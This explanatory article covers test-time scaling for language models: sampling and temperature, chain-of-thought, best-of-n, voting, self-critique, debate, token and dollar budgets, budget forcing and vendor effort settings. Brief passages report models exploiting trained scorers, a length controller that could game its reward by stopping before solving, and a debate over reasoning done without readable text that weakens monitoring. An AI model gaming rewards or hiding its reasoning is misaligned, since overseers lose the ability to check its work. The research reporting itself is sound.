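# Test-time scaling as budgeted decoding: chain-of-thought, best-of-n, self-consistency, self-critique and debate

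## How a language model answers, and why extra computation can help

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Test-time scaling means using more computation when a trained model answers a question, to improve the answer. The extra computation can go into longer reasoning, several answers to the same question, revision, or a debate between copies of the model. Raschka (2026), in *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*, writes that every major provider now relies on some form of it. In his own experiments, such techniques raised a base model's accuracy from about 15 percent to about 52 percent.

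All of these methods repeat one small operation, the choice of the next token.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. The model has a fixed vocabulary of them. At each step the network reads everything in the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities. A decoding program then picks one token, appends it and runs the network again, until an end marker appears or the text hits a length limit. The probability of a whole answer y to a question x is therefore a product with one factor per token:

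P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step. It gives the same text on every run, apart from small numerical differences between machines. It does not always find the most probable full text, because a likely first token can lead to unlikely continuations, and it sometimes gets stuck repeating itself. Even the most probable text can be undesirable, because it may be atypical. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time. The most likely single sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but an ordinary run of that coin is a mix of heads and tails.

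The alternative is sampling, where the program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. The program divides every logit by τ before converting the logits to probabilities, so the probability of token i is proportional to exp(sᵢ/τ), where sᵢ is its logit. As τ approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. At τ = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged, and higher values make them more equal. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. At τ = 0.5 they become about 94 and 6 percent, and at τ = 2 about 67 and 33 percent.

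Temperature matters for methods that rely on several attempts because the attempts need to differ, and a greedy decoder gives the same answer to a question every time. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) drew 40 attempts per question, using a temperature of 0.5 for two of their models and 0.7 for the others.

### Traces, answers and reasoning models

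A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, obtained such chains by putting a few worked examples, usually eight, before the question. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution includes the step 5 + 6 = 11, where an ordinary prompt would give only the 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they showed the steps, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and answered 9. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the technique more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Models much smaller than 100 billion parameters gained nothing and wrote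 fluent chains that made no sense.

The full text of one attempt, including the reasoning and the final answer, is called a trace. A parser then extracts the answer, usually with a crude rule. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after "The answer is". *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines this step as a function that splits an output into reasoning and an answer, with a special value for outputs where no answer is found. Such outputs are fairly common. A trace with correct reasoning can still score zero if the length limit cuts it off just before the answer, or if the answer is in a format the parser doesn't expect. Changing the parser can therefore change a benchmark score even when the model stays the same.

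Since late 2024, most interest has been in reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long traces without worked examples in the prompt. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such training run in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It prompted the model, R1-Zero, to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For each training question, the system drew 16 outputs and scored each on whether its answer was correct and whether it kept to the format. It then compared each score with the group's average and adjusted the model to make the better outputs more probable. The reward did not depend on length or on any particular way of reasoning, but the traces still grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, with more checking and more changes of approach. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, accuracy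 on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over the run, and a vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7 percent.

The rise to 77.9 percent came from training, which changed both what the model could do and how much it wrote by default. Only the final rise, from 77.9 to 86.7 percent, came purely from using more computation with an unchanged model.

### The success rate of one attempt

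A sample is one complete attempt, drawn at random and independently of other attempts. The single-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that one sample answers a given question correctly. It depends on both the question and the set-up, including the prompt, temperature and length limit. The fraction of correct answers among many samples on the same question gives an estimate of p.

A benchmark score is the average of p over all the questions, and the average hides a great deal. Take a test of 100 questions and two models that both score 50 percent. The first has p = 0.5 on every question. The second has p = 1 on fifty questions and p = 0 on the other fifty. Now give each model two attempts per question. The chance that at least one of k samples is correct is

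1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

which for the first model comes to 75 percent on every question. The second model stays at 50, and it would stay there with a thousand attempts. Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, with some questions that they nearly always get, some that they never get, and a contested middle where extra attempts can change the outcome. One consequence is easy to miss. The formula bends downwards as p rises, so anyone who puts the average score into it, in place of the separate values of p, gets a forecast that is too high whenever the questions differ and k is more than one.

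### More steps in sequence

Extra computation can allow a longer chain of steps in which each depends on earlier ones. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Within one pass, results move only upwards, so the top layers' results can reach the bottom layers only when the program writes a token and the next pass reads it. *State over Tokens* (2025) therefore describes the written tokens as the state of the computation, the only thing that persists from one pass to the next.

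Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate the bound in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They count the longest sequence of simple operations, each dependent on the one before, that a model can perform without passing through readable text. For Google's Gemma 3 models at full context length, the count is at most 4,490 for the smallest model they analysed and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations for the smallest model, so a longer prompt adds almost no serial depth, whereas each token the model writes allows another full pass through it.

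In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, if it must answer at once, can solve only problems that suit circuits whose depth doesn't grow with the input. If it can write T intermediate tokens first, it can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Modular addition, which splits easily into parallel parts, needed little depth. Shallow networks that answered directly failed at composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating a logic circuit, but the same networks managed all three when they could write out steps. Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), show that a chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input length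 adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds real power on sequential problems.

These results concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights. They do not show that training finds that setting, and several of the separations depend on unproved, though widely believed, conjectures about circuits. Wei and colleagues provide some evidence about trained models. Before answering, a model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it would have needed. The dots did not change accuracy, and neither did writing the reasoning after the answer. Extra tokens helped when they contained an intermediate result that the next step could use.

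How much serial computation a model can do between two tokens, its depth, varies. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that among models with public weights this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly, but that designs which feed internal states back into the network, with no text in between, could raise it a lot. The question became public in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly runs some of its layers in a loop. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of that of the 2023 model GPT-4 (Hashim, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, 2026). Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), thought Astra could solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". Both claims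 can be true, since a model may now need no written working for a problem that took a page of it in 2022, but still need it for longer problems.

### More attempts, and something to choose between them

The other way to use extra computation is to generate more independent attempts. These can run in parallel, so ten samples can take little longer than one if there is enough hardware. The tokens within a single chain have to be generated in order, because each depends on the ones before it.

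Many short attempts cannot always replace one long chain of reasoning, however. If a question asks where a path of fifty links ends, fifty attempts that each stop after ten links are no substitute for one that follows the path to its end. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove that when the problem is whether points in a network are connected, matching one long chain takes exponentially many short ones on some families of networks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared the two approaches on a long task in which each turn builds on the last. A Gemma 3 model answered each turn many times without reasoning, using as many tokens in total as one reasoned answer would, and a vote picked the result. Voting helped slightly but performed far worse than reasoning. On mathematics and common-sense questions, many short attempts have often done about as well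 as one long chain using the same number of tokens. Snell and colleagues, in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), found that the best mix of sequential revision and parallel sampling depends on how hard the question is.

Sampling several answers also requires a way to choose one of them for the user. Take two independent samples, each right with probability p. Both are right with probability p², and any choice works. If both are wrong, no choice helps. Exactly one is right with probability 2p(1 − p), and a coin flip picks it half the time. The total chance of success is p² + p(1 − p) = p, so the second attempt doubles the computation without improving accuracy. A vote does no better, since two differing answers tie. A chooser that always recognised the right answer would succeed with probability 2p − p², which at p = 0.5 is 75 percent instead of 50. *What, How, Where, and How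 Well?* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for parallel methods in general, where the result depends on whether a correct answer is among the samples and whether the final step finds it.

A selection rule turns several samples into one answer. Some rules, such as a vote over three or more samples, only compare the answers with each other. Others use a verifier, which is anything that scores or checks an answer without access to the correct one. Hariri and colleagues distinguish programs that check an answer by fixed rules from trained models that estimate an answer's quality, and they treat these trained models as stand-ins whose value depends on how they are trained and used.

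For some tasks, a good check takes little computation. A test suite runs a candidate program and reports which tests fail. A proof checker goes through a formal proof line by line and rejects it at the first invalid step. With such a check, drawing more samples can make up for a low p. If p is 0.1 and the check never errs, ten samples yield a correct answer about 65 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if one of the ten is picked at random. Tests are weaker evidence than proofs because a wrong program can pass an incomplete suite, and the chance of this happening grows with the number of programs tried.

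Most questions people ask have no such check. No program can determine which of two legal strategies is wiser, whether a forecast for next year is right, or which summary leaves out the most important point. A trained scorer can estimate how good an answer is, but models learn to exploit scorers, which is why DeepSeek did not use them to train R1-Zero.

Competition mathematics doesn't fit neatly into either of the two groups. In DeepSeek's training, a program graded responses by comparing the number in the model's answer box with the known solution. This check is easy and reliable, but it needs an answer key, which a user with a new problem doesn't have. A method may therefore score well on a mathematics benchmark because of a check that will be unavailable in use.

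### A short chronology

Wei and colleagues published chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, and Wang and colleagues followed in March with self-consistency, which takes a vote over sampled chains. Self-refinement, where a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, and debate between copies of a model both date from 2023. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. By September 2026 products normally had effort settings, which let the user choose how much the model reasons. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, mentions Medium, High, Extra High and Max for Astra. Products that year also ran teams of agents on a single task.

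## Writing a method as a decoder with a budget

Chain-of-thought, voting, revision and debate were invented separately, but each is a procedure that takes a question and a compute budget and returns one answer. This description builds on work from 2024 by Welleck and colleagues, who use the name meta-generation for a program that calls a text generator as a subroutine. Such a program also turns a question into text, so another program can call it, for example to vote over seven debates instead of seven single attempts. Hariri and colleagues made the budget an explicit part of the definition, and the notation below follows theirs.

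### The definition and the scaling curve

Take a question x and a budget B in some declared unit, such as tokens. A budgeted decoder A_B carries out a series of operations o₁, o₂, … and returns one answer. An operation can be writing a token, calling a verifier or counting votes, and each has a cost c(o) in the declared unit. On every question, the costs must satisfy

c(o₁) + c(o₂) + … ≤ B

A method such as self-consistency is a family of decoders, one for each budget. The decoder includes everything that can affect the returned answer, such as the prompt, the temperature, the parser, the verifier and the stopping rule.

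The scaling curve gives the expected result at each budget:

G(B) = E[U(x, A_B(x))]

U measures how good the answer is. On most reasoning benchmarks, U is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so G(B) is the expected accuracy. The expectation E averages over the questions and the decoder's random draws.

This definition doesn't guarantee that G rises with the budget. A decoder that always returns its first sample has a flat curve, however many samples it draws. A curve can also fall. Hariri and colleagues measured one selection rule that did worse with 80 samples to choose from than with a single sample. The best accuracy that any decoder could reach within B never falls as B grows, because a decoder can leave part of its budget unused. To benefit from this, however, someone has to find where the curve peaks, which requires test questions with known answers.

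### A running example

In an invented example with two questions, a single attempt is right with probability p = 0.6 on the easier question and p = 0.4 on the harder one. All wrong attempts at a question give the same wrong answer, so each question gets at most two different answers. Each attempt uses 500 output tokens, so the budget of 3,500 allows seven attempts. A budget of 500 allows only one, so G(500), averaged over the two questions, is 0.5. The curve can change only at multiples of 500 tokens, since a budget of 3,400 allows six attempts, the same as 3,000.

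Assuming that all wrong answers to a question are the same reduces the question to repeated tosses of a biased coin. Real wrong answers usually vary more and would split the vote against the correct answer, so the assumption understates how well voting works.

### Five methods in one notation

In the pseudocode below, `write` runs the model on everything inside its brackets and returns the new text. `answer` is the parser that extracts a final answer, and `score` is a verifier.

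```
chain_of_thought(x, L):
    trace = write(x), stopping after L tokens at most
    return answer(trace)

best_of_n(x, n):
    for i = 1 to n:
        trace[i] = write(x)
        s[i] = score(x, trace[i])
    return answer(the trace with the highest s)

self_consistency(x, n):
    for i = 1 to n:
        trace[i] = write(x)
    return the most frequent answer among the n traces

self_critique(x, r):
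    draft = write(x)
    repeat r times:
        critique = write(x, draft)
        if the critique finds no fault: leave the loop
        draft = write(x, draft, critique)
    return answer(draft)

debate(x, m, r):
    for j = 1 to m:
        reply[j] = write(x)
    repeat r times:
        if all m answers agree: leave the loop
        for j = 1 to m:
            new[j] = write(x, all m replies)
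        reply = new
    return the most frequent answer among the m replies
```

The budget limits the parameters L, n, r and m. In the running example, 3,500 tokens allow n = 7 for self-consistency. If critiques are as long as attempts, the same budget allows r = 3 for self-critique, since each round adds a critique and a new draft to the first attempt. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, likewise counts seven model calls for three rounds of revision. A debate with three agents and one round produces six texts and leaves 500 tokens unused.

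Papers differ on whether the first answers count as a debate round. In the pseudocode, they come before round one, so m agents and r rounds produce m(r + 1) texts. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) counts them as a round, so its debate with four agents and four rounds produces 16 texts instead of 20.

| Method | Budget parameter | What the model generates | Selection rule | Stopping rule | Where the computation goes |
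|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | Trace length L | One trace | None, since there is one answer | End marker or length limit | One trace |
| Best-of-n | Number of samples n | n independent traces | Highest verifier score | After n samples, or at a good enough score | Finished samples |
| Self-consistency | Number of samples n | n independent traces | Plurality vote | After n samples, or once the vote is settled | Finished samples |
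| Self-critique | Number of rounds r | A draft, then critiques and new drafts | The last draft | After r rounds, or when a critique finds no fault | One trace, extended by revision |
| Debate | Agents times rounds | m answers, then m more in each round | Usually a plurality vote over the last answers | After r rounds, or when all agents agree | Finished samples, which feed further traces |

The last column follows Hariri and colleagues, who picture all the texts a model could write as a tree. The question is the root, each possible next token is a branch, and each finished text is a leaf. A decoder can put its computation into a single path, as chain-of-thought does, or into many leaves that it then compares. With a single path, the model can recover from an early misunderstanding only by revising its own text. Independent samples provide alternatives, but each is generated without access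 to the others. Debate combines the two approaches by generating answers in parallel within a round and revising them from one round to the next.

Tree search instead scores partial solutions (prefixes), extends the promising ones and drops the rest. Welleck and colleagues calculate that a search that keeps 16 prefixes and tries 64 extensions of each generates as many tokens as best-of-1,024, but calls the scorer after every step instead of once per solution. The main danger is a wrong score early on, because once the search has dropped every prefix that leads to a correct answer, further computation cannot recover one.

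### Scores, votes and awkward cases

Pan and Zhao (2025), in *Can Past Experience Accelerate LLM Reasoning?*, reduce test-time methods to an even shorter form, in which a decoder generates candidates, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. This fits best-of-n exactly. For voting, the score has to apply to an answer rather than a single trace, since it depends on how many traces reach that answer.

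Score-weighted voting connects the two selection rules. Each trace yᵢ has a score s(yᵢ), and the decoder returns the answer a with the largest total:

Σᵢ s(yᵢ) · 1[answer(yᵢ) = a]

The bracket is 1 when the trace gives answer a and 0 otherwise. *Score × Decoder* (Cheng, Lin and Yang, 2026) points out that the weighted vote is a plain vote if all the scores are equal and becomes best-of-n if nearly all the answers are different. Suppose one trace answers 12 with a score of 0.9, while two traces answer 15 with scores of 0.5 each. Best-of-n returns 12, while a plain vote returns 15, as does the weighted vote, by 1.0 to 0.9. If the two lower scores drop to 0.4, the weighted vote switches to 12. The score and the rule that uses it are separate choices, but they interact. In the paper's experiments with a small Qwen model, no score was best under every rule.

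A full specification also covers cases that short pseudocode leaves out. Seven votes on two answers cannot tie, but if the length limit cuts off one trace before its answer, the remaining six votes may split three to three. Hariri and colleagues therefore require a fixed tie-breaking rule and a fallback for when no trace contains a valid answer. Best-of-n with a test suite needs a similar fallback for when every program fails. On hard questions, these cases can be common enough to change the score.

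### What the budget has to pay for

The simplest way to measure the budget is to count the tokens the model writes across all calls for one question. The count includes critiques, debate turns, discarded samples and reasoning that the user never sees. According to Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* documentation page for its Claude models, users pay for the full reasoning even when the response summarizes or omits it. In the page's example usage record, 312 of 348 output tokens are reasoning.

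Hariri and colleagues divide the total into generation and evaluation:

C_total = C_gen + C_eval

Evaluation covers verifier calls, decisions about when to stop, and the final selection, so methods that draw the same number of samples can use very different amounts of compute. In the running example, counting votes takes almost none. A verifier that writes a 200-token judgement of each attempt raises the total to 700 tokens per candidate, so the budget allows five candidates instead of seven. Some selection rules compare every pair of answers, which means 21 comparisons for seven samples but 3,160 for 80.

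A budget should count input tokens separately from output tokens. A model must read the question on every call, and in revision and debate it also reads earlier answers. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) puts reading and writing under one token budget, so every peer answer that an agent reads leaves it fewer tokens for reasoning. Self-consistency doesn't involve reading earlier answers, while self-refinement re-reads the last draft in each round. Yang and colleagues matched their debates at 16 generated texts, using two, four or eight agents. Every agent reads all the answers from the previous round, so the three versions involve 28, 48 and 64 readings of an earlier answer, compared with none for 16 independent samples.

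The table below applies this accounting to the running example, assuming a 100-token question and prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. It leaves out the instructions in the prompts, and the self-critique decoder re-reads only its latest draft.

| Decoder | Tokens written | Tokens read | Tokens written one after another | Dollars per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
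| One long trace | 3,500 | 100 | 3,500 | 17.60 |
| Seven samples and a vote | 3,500 | 700 | 500 | 18.20 |
| Five samples, each with a 200-token judgement | 3,500 | 3,500 | 700 | 21.00 |
| One draft and three rounds of self-critique | 3,500 | 5,200 | 3,500 | 22.70 |
| Three agents and one round of debate | 3,000 | 5,100 | 1,000 | 20.10 |

Seven samples and three rounds of self-critique produce the same amount of output, but self-critique costs about 25 percent more in dollars. The gap would grow with longer answers or more expensive input. A dollar figure is useful because it combines the costs of input, output and different models. But prices change, and providers often charge less for input they have recently processed, so the figure is hard to reuse without the underlying token counts.

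Measuring each method's compute in its own unit is riskier. Pan and Zhao count answers for best-of-n, tree nodes for tree search, refined answers for self-refinement and tokens for long reasoning. This works for testing whether a given method needs less compute as a model gains experience with similar questions, but it would mislead anyone comparing methods with each other. In the running example, seven samples use 3,500 tokens, while seven rounds of self-critique use 7,500.

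### Latency

Latency, the time a user waits for an answer, does not always add up the way token counts do. If seven samples run at once, their token counts add up but their running times overlap, whereas three rounds of self-critique have to generate all 3,500 tokens in order. Latency also depends on the machine and how many other requests it is handling, which is why Mirzaei counts generated tokens instead. Hariri and colleagues recommend reporting latency, peak memory and throughput separately from the budget.

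*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) approximates the difference with two token counts. The total budget counts the input and output of every call, including discarded branches. The sequential budget counts only the calls on the path that leads to the final answer. By these definitions, seven samples and a vote have a total budget of 4,200 tokens and a sequential budget of 600. For three rounds of self-critique, both budgets are 8,700 tokens because every call is on the path.

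In their own method, Parallel-Distill-Refine, the model writes several drafts in parallel, condenses them into a short summary and starts the next round from that summary alone. One version writes eight drafts in the first round, four in the second and one in the third. The total count grows with every draft, but the sequential count depends mainly on the number of rounds.

The sequential count only roughly approximates waiting time. It counts input and output the same way, although a model reads input much faster than it writes output. A vote also has to wait for the slowest sample, which may be far longer than the one whose answer wins.

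### Caps, averages and targets

The definition of a budgeted decoder requires a hard cap, which holds on every question. Enforcing the cap takes care when traces vary in length. Suppose the budget is 3,500 tokens, and an attempt uses 500 on average but may use up to 1,000. If the first six attempts use 3,000 tokens, a seventh will probably fit into the remaining 500. But under the rule of Hariri and colleagues, the decoder may start an operation only if its worst-case token use still fits. It can either stop at six attempts or start a seventh with a limit of 500 tokens, which may cut off the answer.

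An average budget lets a decoder use more tokens on some questions if it uses fewer on others. Pan and Zhao's version of best-of-n, for example, stops as soon as a candidate's score reaches a threshold. If the verifier never errs, sampling until the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, or about 833 tokens for the easier question in the running example and 1,250 for the harder one. Both are far below 3,500. But the first seven attempts at the harder question all fail about 2.8 percent of the time, and without a cap the decoder would then exceed 3,500. An operator with thousands of questions may care only about the average, but one who has promised a maximum price or waiting time needs the cap.

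A decoder can have a fixed maximum and still stop early. A vote over seven samples can stop once one answer has four votes, because the remaining samples cannot change the result. In the running example, this takes 5.7 samples on average for either question, or about 2,850 tokens, and never more than 3,500 tokens. It returns the same answer as the full vote. Stopping early is slower than running all seven samples at once, because the samples must run one after another or in small batches for any to be skipped. A stopping rule can use only what the model has already written, and discarding a bad trace after it is finished saves no tokens.

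A target is weaker than either, because spending may fall above or below it. Anthropic's settings for Claude include both caps and targets. The `max_tokens` setting is a hard cap on the output of one request, including reasoning. The effort setting is guidance and doesn't set a specific number of tokens. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the older reasoning budget setting as "a target" too. For longer jobs with tool use, Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an allowance for the whole job, with a countdown that the model can read. The allowance is "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may exceed it if it is in the middle of an action.

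Such a job usually takes several requests, and `max_tokens` applies to each one separately, so a cap of 10,000 tokens allows 50,000 tokens of output over five requests. To turn these settings into a budgeted decoder, the operator also has to limit the number of requests or keep a running total outside the model.

The size of a budget also depends on which tokens count towards it. In an example from Anthropic, Claude checks some code for security problems over three requests. It writes 15,000 tokens and reads 4,000 tokens of tool results, so the task budget falls by 19,000. But the program resends the whole conversation with each request, so it sends about 20,820 input tokens in total. Adding the 15,000 output tokens gives about 35,820, more than twice what Claude wrote.

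## Chain-of-thought and how long to let the model reason

The simplest budgeted decoder writes one trace, and its budget is the maximum length L of that trace. Because a transformer can do only limited serial work between written tokens, a cap far below the number of dependent steps in a problem can prevent the model from solving it. But the theoretical results on chain-of-thought don't give the number of tokens a trained model needs for a particular question, so operators have to find a good L by measurement.

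### What a cap does to accuracy

Suppose 50 percent of a model's traces finish within 500 tokens, 80 percent within 1,000 and 95 percent within 2,000. Finished traces are right 70 percent of the time. When a trace hits the cap, the program makes the model answer at once, and these forced answers are right 20 percent of the time. If F(L) is the share of traces that finish within L tokens, accuracy is

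G(L) = 0.7 · F(L) + 0.2 · (1 − F(L))

| Cap in tokens | Traces that finish | Accuracy with forced answers | Accuracy if unfinished traces score zero | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 45% | 35% | 375 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 60% | 56% | 550 |
| 2,000 | 95% | 67.5% | 66.5% | 675 |

The last column assumes that the lengths at which traces finish are spread evenly between one cap and the next, and it ignores the few tokens of a forced answer. Quadrupling the cap raises average use by only 80 percent, because most traces stop before they reach it. Doubling the cap from 1,000 to 2,000 gains 7.5 points and adds an average of 125 tokens per question, rather than the full 1,000.

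Raising the cap changes accuracy by the share of traces that finish between the two caps, times the difference between their accuracy and that of forced answers. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens therefore adds 15 percent times 50 points, or 7.5 points. The example optimistically assumes that traces finishing late are right as often as those finishing early, though long traces tend to come from hard questions. If the late traces were right only 40 percent of the time, the gain would shrink to 3 points. At 10 percent, the higher cap would lower accuracy by 1.5 points.

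A hard cap in a commercial product may not force an answer. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models warns that a response that reaches its `max_output_tokens` limit comes back as "incomplete", possibly with no visible text, and that the customer still pays for the input and the reasoning. It recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. For responses that hit the cap, Anthropic's *Steering thinking* recommends raising the cap if the questions needed the reasoning, and lowering the effort setting if the model was overthinking them.

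### Budget forcing

A program that controls decoding can shorten or lengthen a reasoning trace. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this budget forcing in *s1*. To end the reasoning, the program appends the marker that normally closes it, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model then gives its current best answer. To prolong the reasoning, the program blocks that marker when the model starts to generate it and appends "Wait" instead.

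```
budget_forcing(x, L, w):
    trace = empty
    repeat:
        continue the trace until the model tries to stop
            or the trace has L tokens
        if the trace has L tokens or w = 0: leave the loop
        append "Wait" to the trace
        w = w - 1
    append the end-of-reasoning marker
    return answer(write(x, trace))
```

In one example, the model counted the letter r in "raspberry", reached 2 and was about to stop. After the program added "Wait", the model reread the question, counted again and answered 3.

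The model, s1-32B, began as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that did not write long reasoning by default. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Budget forcing then raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50.0 to 56.7 percent, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. Accuracy also rose from 56.6 to 59.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and from 92.6 to 93.0 percent on 500 competition problems from the MATH collection.

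The AIME curve flattened when the program blocked six of the model's attempts to end its reasoning. Blocking too many attempts can send the model into repetitive loops, which use tokens without adding any reasoning. Asking the model to continue also gives it no information about whether its answer was wrong.

The paper also reports that voting over up to 64 answers from the original Qwen model did not match s1-32B. But the original model lacked the extra training on 1,000 traces, so this result doesn't separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of training. A better-supported advantage of budget forcing is that the program can enforce a length limit exactly, whereas a model may ignore one in its prompt. This requires access to the reasoning while the model writes it, which OpenAI's customers, for instance, do not have.

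### Training a model to keep to a length

Cutting off a reasoning trace can interrupt a calculation just before it reaches a result. A model that has learned to work within a limit can instead choose a shorter method from the start. In 2025, Aggarwal and Welleck trained such a model, L1, to keep to a length stated in its prompt.

The obvious way to teach a model brevity is to set its reward to correctness minus λ times the number of tokens. This penalty is the same for useful and useless tokens. Suppose the reward for a correct answer is 1, the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, and a 500-token check raises the chance of a correct answer by 3 percentage points. The check adds 0.03 to the expected reward but subtracts 0.05 for length, so training discourages it.

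*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) gives the model several problems with one shared token limit and rewards the fraction it answers correctly, instead of applying a fixed penalty for length. Extra reasoning on one problem, such as a long check, then lowers the reward only if it leaves too little room for another. If the model has a 60 percent chance of solving each problem it reaches, getting through all five problems in a batch with concise traces, rather than only three with wordy ones, raises the expected reward by 2 × 0.6 / 5 = 0.24.

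*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a controller to manage a model's reasoning within a token budget. If the reward penalises only tokens beyond the budget, the controller can avoid the penalty by stopping before the question is solved. The method therefore penalises wrong answers for leaving budget unused as well as for exceeding it, while correct answers lose reward only for exceeding it. Deviations of up to 10 percent carry no penalty.

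The budget can also depend on the question. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes basing it on the shorter successful traces that the current model writes for the same input. If the budget is 500 tokens, a successful 900-token trace is 80 percent over and loses some of its reward, while a 300-token trace earns no bonus over a 500-token one. When there are too few successful traces to compare, training does not penalize length.

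Training runs have a hard length limit too, and a tight one can damage the model. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) compares limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens for a robot-control model trained on the same data. The 4,000-token limit substantially hurt complex reasoning, and raising it to 16,000 improved results while making outputs only moderately longer. The developers didn't go much higher because that would have made their reward for brevity ineffective.

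### Effort settings in current products

Most customers of the large developers now choose a named level of effort instead of a number of reasoning tokens. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a thinking budget of 128 to 32,768 tokens, although Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes this budget as a soft limit. Gemini 3 replaced the number with levels such as "low", "medium" and "high", which Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* calls relative guidelines that don't guarantee a number of tokens. OpenAI lists seven values, from "none" to "max", but each model supports only some of them, and GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, doesn't support "none".

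Claude Fable 5.2 has five effort levels, from low to max. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the setting affects tool calls and visible text as well as reasoning, so an agent at low effort makes fewer calls. *Effort* recommends starting at high, which gives most of the gain in capability, and moving up only after measuring a benefit. At max, the model is slower and more expensive than at the next level down, often for a small gain.

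Effort levels with the same name are not equivalent across models. Anthropic warns that the same level produces a different amount of reasoning on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5. The default also changed from high on Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5, so upgrading lowers the level for any program that doesn't set it. A setting may also add parallel work. Raschka (2026) notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that the Ultra mode of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol uses about as much effort as Max but divides the work among four subagents.

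Developers disclose only some of how they train these settings. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, collect what five makers of open-weight models have published:

| Model | How the effort setting works |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Training teaches the model to follow an effort keyword in the system prompt |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | The program interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a token budget |
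| DeepSeek-V4 | One model learns from several specialists, each trained with its own length penalty and context window |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Training penalises traces that exceed a token budget set for each problem |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | Training gives the model a numerical effort value and charges for each token |

Qwen3's method is the first half of budget forcing. The other methods train the model itself to respond differently to different instructions. Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe the training, but it shows that the system writes the effort value into the prompt. Sun and colleagues point out that rewards based on length don't ensure that a higher setting beats a lower one on each question.

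### What higher effort buys

To measure the difference, Sun and colleagues ran eight models at every setting they could afford, keeping the tasks and prompts fixed. The models were three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of the benchmarks, AIME 2026 (30 problems, ten attempts each) and GPQA Diamond (four attempts each), needed a single response per attempt. In the other two, the model worked as an agent over many steps, on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and on 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. Cost limited the agents to one run per task at each setting.

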